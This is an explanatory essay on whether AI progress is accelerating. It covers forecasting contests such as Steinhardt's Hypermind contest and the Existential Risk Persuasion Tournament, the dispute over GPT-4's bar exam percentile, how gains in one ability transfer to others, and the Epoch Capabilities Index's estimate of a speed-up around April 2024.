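# Is AI progress accelerating, and what do gains in one ability say about general intelligence?

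## What counts as acceleration, and what it means for an ability to carry over

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most public attention has gone to large language models, programs that read and write text. These models have improved quickly, but researchers disagree about whether the improvement is speeding up and what it means. A model that gets better at competition mathematics, for example, may or may not be getting better at running a hospital ward. This second disagreement matters for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most or all cognitive work, because forecasters have to infer many unmeasured abilities from the ones that have been measured.

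### How language models learn, and how researchers test them

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, picks among the likely ones with some randomness, appends its pick and repeats the process. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described this loop plainly in *What Will Transformers Transform?* in March 2023. The probabilities come from training. Engineers first run the model over a vast body of text and, after each guess at the next word, adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Next they train it on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the engineers adjust the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

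In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model to reach the public. Users already knew that older models often did better when asked to work step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to do this at length before answering, without being asked. Developers could now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer, whereas before they had mostly needed to build a bigger one. They also trained models much more on problems whose answers a program can check, which in practice meant a lot of mathematics and code.

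Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% on it and the best model of the time scored 39%, and that reasoning models passed the experts within roughly a year. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Frontier models (the most capable of their day) score above 90% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, but about 6.5% of its questions have errors in the answer key, so the last few points measure very little. When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading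 It* points out that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so they cannot be combined into a long trend line.

### Fast, faster than expected, accelerating

People often run three claims about pace together. The plainest is that progress is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts picks out three points from METR's original series:

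- GPT-2 (2019): about 2 seconds
- GPT-4 (2023): about 5 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025): about 50 minutes

Later models have gone far past fifty minutes, but these three points are enough to work with. The horizon grew 150-fold in about 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, then tenfold in about 23 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In both stretches it doubled about every seven months, so progress was fast but steady when counted in doublings. In minutes, though, the first stretch added five and the second added forty-five in about half the time, which looks like a steep acceleration. A claim that progress is accelerating is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the scale. Three rounded points also wouldn't show a modest change of pace, and METR's own analysis, as Margondai and colleagues summarise it, allows for a possible acceleration in 2024.

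An invented benchmark separates the other two claims.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Outcome A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Outcome B | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 5, 10, 15 |

Both outcomes end 15 points above the forecast. In Outcome A, progress doesn't accelerate; the forecasters underestimated its rate from the first year. In Outcome B, the rate itself rises. The final score alone doesn't show which one happened, so a record of scores beating forecasts is weak evidence of acceleration. Progress can also accelerate and still fall short of a forecast, as it would have in Outcome B if the forecasters had expected 75 in the third year.

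### Three ways for abilities to be related

Suppose a researcher tests thirty models in algebra and contract law, and finds that the models with high algebra scores mostly have high law scores too. This correlation across models could arise simply because some were trained with more computing power and more text, and so do better at nearly everything, even if learning algebra didn't help any of them with law.

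Suppose a company trains one of those thirty models on a million more algebra problems and changes nothing else. The gain has transferred only if the model's law score also rises, however strongly algebra and law scores correlate across the thirty. Only a before-and-after experiment like this shows that improving one ability improves another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing before ChatGPT in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), described transfer as an open problem for machine learning and as fundamental to how people learn. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) raises the same concern in statistical terms, arguing that when a system learns by reducing its error on past data, there are grounds to expect success only on cases those data cover. The paper also acknowledges that very large networks can generalise surprisingly well, so theory alone does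 not settle whether a gain will transfer.

Finally, suppose a law firm gives the model real contracts to work on. Whether the exam score predicts the quality of that work is another separate question, because an exam question includes everything needed to answer it and a client's file usually does not. Second Thoughts recalls that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Mitchell partly blames the names given to benchmarks. Researchers call a test "reading comprehension" after the skill they hope it measures, and headlines announce that machines now read better than people. But the test covers only a narrow version of the skill, and a program can sometimes pass it by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. She borrows a remedy from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 advised a colleague tempted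 to label a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" to label it "G0034" instead and see whether it still impressed anyone.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, distinguishes performance from competence. Performance is how well someone or something does a given task, and competence is the wider ability that a person who did the task that well would normally have. People constantly infer one another's competence from performance, and they are usually right. In one of Brooks's examples, a traveller who gets sensible directions from a stranger also asks her how to pay on the bus. In another, someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, and listeners assume that the speaker knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. The same inference failed for the image-labelling programs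 of 2017, which could produce the caption but could not answer a single question about Frisbees.

Brooks (2015) had drawn the same distinction earlier, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He observed that dozens of laptop chess programs outranked every human player in history, yet none could explain to a pupil why one kind of move is good. Progress can also exceed forecasts and still be narrow. Brooks granted that image labelling had come much further by 2014 than practitioners would have predicted five years earlier, but the image-labelling programs would label a jumbled collage of baby parts "baby".

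*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal explanation of why a few correct answers can show that a person understands a concept. It treats a person's grasp of a concept as a rule that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid. Only one rule is correct, and people hold only a few of the many possible wrong ones, which they apply consistently. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any rule a human might hold that gets them all right must be the correct one. This guarantee covers only human rules. If a model can hold a rule that no person would, it can pass the whole keystone and still go wrong elsewhere, a pattern the paper names after Potemkin villages.

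"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept. They also misjudged whether a given example fit the concept more than a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, was the best of the seven at sorting examples but tied for the worst at editing them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well do better. The paper's argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept such as slant rhyme can reliably spot an example,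 which a teacher might dispute.

The other half of the problem is how people judge models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again. Across nearly 19,000 such judgements, people were more cautious than Brooks might suggest, and for most randomly chosen pairs of questions they did not change their minds. When they did, they followed regular patterns, which were a poor match for how some models performed. Where mistakes had serious consequences, a short interaction left people overconfident about the largest models, and GPT-4 could do worse than weaker models on the questions people would choose to give it.

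A toy example in the same paper shows how that can happen. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who sees the second model solve a hard integral in several variables assumes it can do all calculus, because any mathematician who could solve that integral could also do single-variable calculus. The user then gives it all their calculus problems, including the single-variable ones it gets wrong, but gives the first model only arithmetic. As a result, the second model has a higher error rate in use, even though it is more capable.

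Brooks's examples are now dated. Current chatbots can answer the Frisbee questions. In 2023 Brooks wrote that GPT models cannot reason; Margondai and colleagues recount that two years later a Google DeepMind system earned an officially certified gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems written for the competition. His recent objections are more about bodies and memory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that a child of three or four can find its way around a cluttered house it has never seen, including the stairs, and that no home robot has done this even in a laboratory demonstration. He still doubts that today's methods will produce every ability people want from them. The older essays' warning against inferring broad ability from performance on one task still stands, but its force depends on the latest evidence of how far a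 model's abilities spread.

### From rising scores to general intelligence

The first-step fallacy is a similar leap made about a whole field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and used it for the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum that ends in true AI, so any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell, who retells the story, lists the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3 as later "first steps".

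GPT-3 fits poorly on that list because its successors went on to graduate science and olympiad mathematics, a much wider range than Deep Blue's successors showed. The fallacy is to treat one advance as proof that progress will continue all the way to general intelligence, and pointing it out does not prove that progress will stop short. The record of past hype doesn't settle the question either. Brooks lists many techniques since the 1960s that enthusiasts took as signs of coming human-level machines, then asks whether he is "just pattern matching" in expecting the newest one to disappoint as well.

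Much of the public argument is that scores are rising faster, so ability in general is rising faster, so AGI will come sooner. The first claim assumes that the scale is sensible and that the scores reflect ability. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, models given only the bug report find the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's own code collections than in others. This suggests that the models have partly memorised the material.

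Higher test scores show a gain in general ability only if the improvement extends to tasks that nobody tested. A past correlation between tests is weak evidence that it does, because developers choose what to train on, and the correlation can break if they train harder on whatever the benchmarks measure. Broad improvement could come from transfer between abilities. It could also come without transfer if a developer trained every important ability separately, though this is quick only where results are easy to check. In either case, the tests must also predict performance on real work.

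The last step, from faster general progress to an earlier AGI, assumes that the rate will hold and that no essential ability lags far behind the rest. In MIT Technology Review, Brooks uses the iPod to caution against the first assumption. An iPod for $400 or less held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007, a doubling almost every year. If that trend had continued, the figure would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Once the device could hold any reasonable person's music and films, nobody had a reason to pay for more. On the second assumption, Second Thoughts compares AI to manufacturing, where costs fall as output grows, but much more slowly for wind turbines than for transistors. AI may likewise improve at different speeds on different kinds of work, and a goal that requires all of them can't be reached until the slowest has improved enough.

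How long that wait lasts depends on the definition of AGI. Second Thoughts uses the term for AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Brooks, in the MIT Technology Review essay, uses it for autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world". Robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 figures that Margondai and colleagues cite, so a system could take over much of office work and still be far from AGI in Brooks's sense.

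## Forecasts made before 2022 and 2023, compared with what models achieved

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on how fast AI would improve. AI researchers rarely write down numerical forecasts, so the contest is one of the few records of what informed people expected before the language models of 2022 and 2023 appeared. The forecasters expected much less progress than occurred. Their error doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, because forecasters can also misjudge a steady pace, as in Outcome A of the invented benchmark above.

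### Steinhardt's contest

The forecasting platform Hypermind ran the contest. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH is a collection of about 12,000 school competition problems that require a worked-out answer. The computer science undergraduates who tried it got between 40% and 90% right. MMLU is the 57-subject exam described earlier. One of the two vision benchmarks tested whether a program could recognise what was happening in a video clip, and the other tested whether it could still classify pictures that someone had subtly altered to fool it.

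Participants gave a probability distribution over the possible scores rather than a single number. This let Steinhardt check both how far the middle estimate was from the result and whether the result fell inside the 90% credible interval, the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a rule that rewards them for stating the probabilities they actually believe, but the prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark across all four years.

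| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the 90% intervals. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their middle estimate for June 2025 was 52%, so models reached that score roughly three years early. The vision forecasts were much closer, and on altered images the models did worse than forecast. Steinhardt found this combination somewhat worrying because it suggested that general capabilities were advancing faster than robustness.

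Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution contest participants could enter. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought a wider distribution might have brought the MMLU result inside his interval, but he did not think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contest participants had.

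The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Taking the most common answer helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another. The same two steps raised the score of a version of PaLM about a ninth of the size from 4.4% to 43.4%.

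"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" warned that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecast extrapolated from model size alone would therefore have missed most of the later jump in accuracy.

Google's researchers published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier published score they listed was 6.9%, the same as when the contest opened. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Because the score can jump 40 points in a day, annual readings are a poor guide to its underlying rate of improvement.

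Minerva's mathematical training carried over unevenly to other tests. The largest model gained about 25 points on MATH with one answer per problem, but 2 points on simpler school word problems and 5 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The smaller model, which trained on four times as much of the new material, gained 19 points on the word problems.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a model from its GPT-3.5 series. It released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on benchmarks and on exams written for people.

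| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (marked 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (marked 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (marked out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 260, below 5th percentile | 392, below 5th percentile |

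The gains were large in many subjects but absent in others, most obviously in writing. In a blind comparison on 5,214 user-submitted prompts, raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time. That is a clear lead, but on about 30% of prompts they did not prefer GPT-4's answer, despite its far better exam results.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to predict its final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing used in training and c is the loss that more computing can't remove. The prediction was accurate, although the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. A similar method, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing, predicted GPT-4's performance well on most of the HumanEval problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest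 group. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict.

One contest participant later disclosed that they had skipped an MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it became public. A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster lacks information that someone else already has.

### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most publicised result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the exam. It placed that score at about the 90th percentile of test takers and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

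Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source in OpenAI's report for GPT-4's percentile on the exam. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. A chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

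Compared with July candidates, the same score falls to about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and between the 45th and 48th among people who passed. GPT-4 ranked much lower on the essays, which make up half the exam, at about the 42nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 15th among those who passed. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers graded the essays.

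Those researchers rejected the re-analysis, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The percentile doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* gives its score in the original study as 297, above the country's highest pass mark, Arizona's 273. It also reports that the GPT series went from zero to nearly 76% on the multiple-choice section in about four years. GPT-4 was clearly much better than GPT-3.5, but a leap from the 10th to the 90th percentile depends on the February candidates as well as on the models.

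### The second year

By 30 June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained to write out solutions step by step. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, from GPT-4 itself.

Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, after seeing Minerva. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th, so neither was a surprise. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again gave almost no probability to the MMLU score that models reached, even though Steinhardt had warned them. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, when, by his estimate, combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%.

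He had also written down his reasons, so readers can check whether he was right by luck. He could easily imagine a gain of about 14 points on MATH from sources such as better step-by-step prompting and more mathematical training data. The actual gain was 19 points, partly from the same sources. He mainly overlooked that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. His reasoning was fairly accurate, but two questions are too few to establish anyone's forecasting skill.

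In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI and several other global risks. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. The AI questions looked further into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, published the first results in 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

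| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they also tended to underestimate it. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024 as actually was. Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

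Low spending forecasts may have contributed to the error. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect developers to spend little on larger models will expect less capable models, even if they correctly judge how much each extra dollar improves them.

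MATH and MMLU can no longer measure much progress. Models have scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and MMLU is saturated, as explained earlier. The olympiad is also close to its limit as a test, since several AI systems earned perfect scores in July 2026.

### Do repeated misses show acceleration?

Scores from two successive years of Steinhardt's contest show that progress slowed on MATH, the benchmark where the first-year forecast was furthest off. The best score rose by 43 points in the first year and 19 in the second. Progress also slowed when measured by the share of remaining errors that models eliminated, which was 47% in the first year and 39% in the second.

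Whether progress on MMLU sped up depends on the measure. The gain shrank from 23.5 points to 19, but the share of remaining errors eliminated rose from 42% to 58%. Two intervals per benchmark are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a large forecasting error can come just before a slowdown. The Hypermind forecasters predicted acceleration on MATH, with larger gains each year to 2025, yet their forecast for the first year was far too low.

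A single underestimate might be bad luck, but repeated underestimates are reasonable evidence of acceleration if the forecasters adjusted after each one. Progress would then have to be speeding up faster than they were adjusting. In the second year, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd had adjusted, and the results landed well inside their distributions. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again, but they had passed over evidence that was already public, so their second miss seems to reflect slow learning more than faster progress.

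The misses are also less independent than they appear. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all test language models, so someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would be wrong on all four. The olympiad result came three years later, but tournament participants forecast it in 2022, so their forecasts reflected nothing people learned afterward.

The pattern is weaker still across a broader set of questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked where the results of 69 resolved questions fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, results should land at high and low percentiles equally often, and overall they did. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so the direction of the errors depended on what the organisers chose to ask. Prieto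 doubted that all of the non-benchmark questions were good measures of AI progress. One, for example, tracked supercomputers that people mostly use for simulations.

The best evidence for the reply comes from milestones that benchmarks do not capture. In 2016 and again in mid-2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Planned Obsolescence judged the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, though progress came sooner than expected in language and programming and later in robotics and game playing. The 2022 answers were worse. Researchers expected AI to need years to do tasks such as writing a high school history essay, but ChatGPT arrived a few months later. They answered around the time of the MATH surprise, so a surprising benchmark result did not reliably change what people expected on other tasks.

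Even in this survey, part of the error was about what AI could already do. Critics pointed out that respondents had predicted a future date for at least one milestone that AI had clearly already reached. People also disagreed about which milestones ChatGPT met. For example, the essay milestone required high marks, but one teacher who graded two of ChatGPT's history essays rated them below average.

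More recently, 421 survey respondents predicted what several measures would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, analysed their forecasts.

| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
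| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter and social media account about AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were among the people least likely to underestimate AI, so their accuracy is weak evidence about what experts in general had learned. Even so, their revenue forecast was too low by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but Epoch AI calculated that a correct one, combined with the upper end of the growth rates that many respondents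 assumed, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Accurate forecasts don't rule out acceleration, since the forecasters may have correctly expected the pace to rise. The surprises of 2022 and 2023 are good evidence that most people had underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence that improvement was speeding up in those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index combining many benchmarks and dates the faster rate from about April 2024, after those surprises.

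## Trends in combined benchmark scores

Benchmarks now saturate so quickly that a single one rarely covers enough years to show a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI points out that a much harder benchmark doesn't help, because weak models and even weaker ones both score near zero on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model.

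### How the index puts benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory lets statisticians compare AI models that have no benchmark in common, provided those models share enough benchmarks with others. Educational testers developed the method to compare students who took different exams. Suppose one model is tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another is tested on the medium benchmark and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show which model is stronger. The first model's two scores show how much harder the medium benchmark is than the easy one, and the second model's scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is than the medium one.

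Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express the idea in one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
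- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. In WeirdML, models write programs that learn unusual classification tasks. ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

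| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point gain in capability raises scores by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress looks much faster on ARC-AGI alone than on WeirdML alone.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would do little to link the tests. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the real scores. The fit didn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computing that went into them, so the method doesn't force the estimated capabilities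 to rise steadily over time.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

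A model's score can also change after its release, even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Llama 3-70B, a Meta model from April 2024, scored 119.1 in one edition and 122.6 in a later one.

### The break in April 2024

To test whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It compared a single straight line through those records with two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break.

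| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A line with a break has more adjustable parameters than a straight one, so it will always fit at least as well. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters, and the broken line scored better on both. When it repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the data, the broken line scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. This is reasonably good support for a faster rate, given only 17 records. But the analysis didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so it doesn't show that the change was sudden.

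Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from roughly 8 to 16 ECI points. Their data came from the same collection, so this is more a check on the method than independent evidence. They also tested their detection procedure on simulated data. When the simulated rate of progress doubled, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months. When the rate stayed constant, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. The speed-up in the real data was 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of two. They recommend treating a detected break as a reason to investigate further.

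The years of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 and 2023, fall in the slower stretch before the break. But that stretch's average of 8 points a year combines a fast period and a slow one. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the best score rose about 17 points in 15 months, from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023. That is close to the rate after the break. Over the next 11 months, the record rose by less than one point, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. So people who felt that AI was moving fast when GPT-4 appeared may have been right.

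The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116 and GPT-4's from 115 to 133, so the gain between them could be anywhere from almost nothing to over 40 points. Researchers tested the older models on few of the index's benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns against relying on its central estimates for the years before 2023. It normally leaves those models out but added them for this analysis, though it says excluding them doesn't change its conclusions much. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the usual exclusion a mistake, arguing that a longer series would show whether the method can adapt once today's benchmarks saturate.

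Public impressions are also a poor guide to the size of later gains. Ho and colleagues estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, though many people found the later step less impressive. They suggest that people were less impressed because several other strong models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They concede that their GPT-3 figure rests on sparse data and may be wrong.

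### Reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that had set a record for their type. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Their line also starts about 5 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of gains by non-reasoning models.

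| Model | Release | Type | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Non-reasoning | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Non-reasoning | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Non-reasoning | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150 | None (fixed) |
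| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Reasoning | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model released by mid-August 2026. If the trend continues, a record-setting model at the end of 2026 would score about 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

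Progress since September 2024 has been fast but steady. The best score rose by about 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by about 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. On this index, AI progress accelerated once, around 2024, with no sign of a second acceleration. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would look for a rate that keeps rising.

The faster rate seems to begin slightly too early for reasoning training to explain all of it. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and shortly after the end of its 90% interval. This gap could be a side effect of Epoch AI's method, which required the two lines to meet. A sudden jump in September would then pull the start of the steeper line back to an earlier month.

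Progress among non-reasoning models may also have sped up. The best score among them rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11 points from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, and each step took about a year. A single slope of 6 points a year doesn't show that difference. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough to make the flat first year doubtful, but the second year's gain is too large to be explained by uncertainty in the scores. Comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models also partly compares two periods, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

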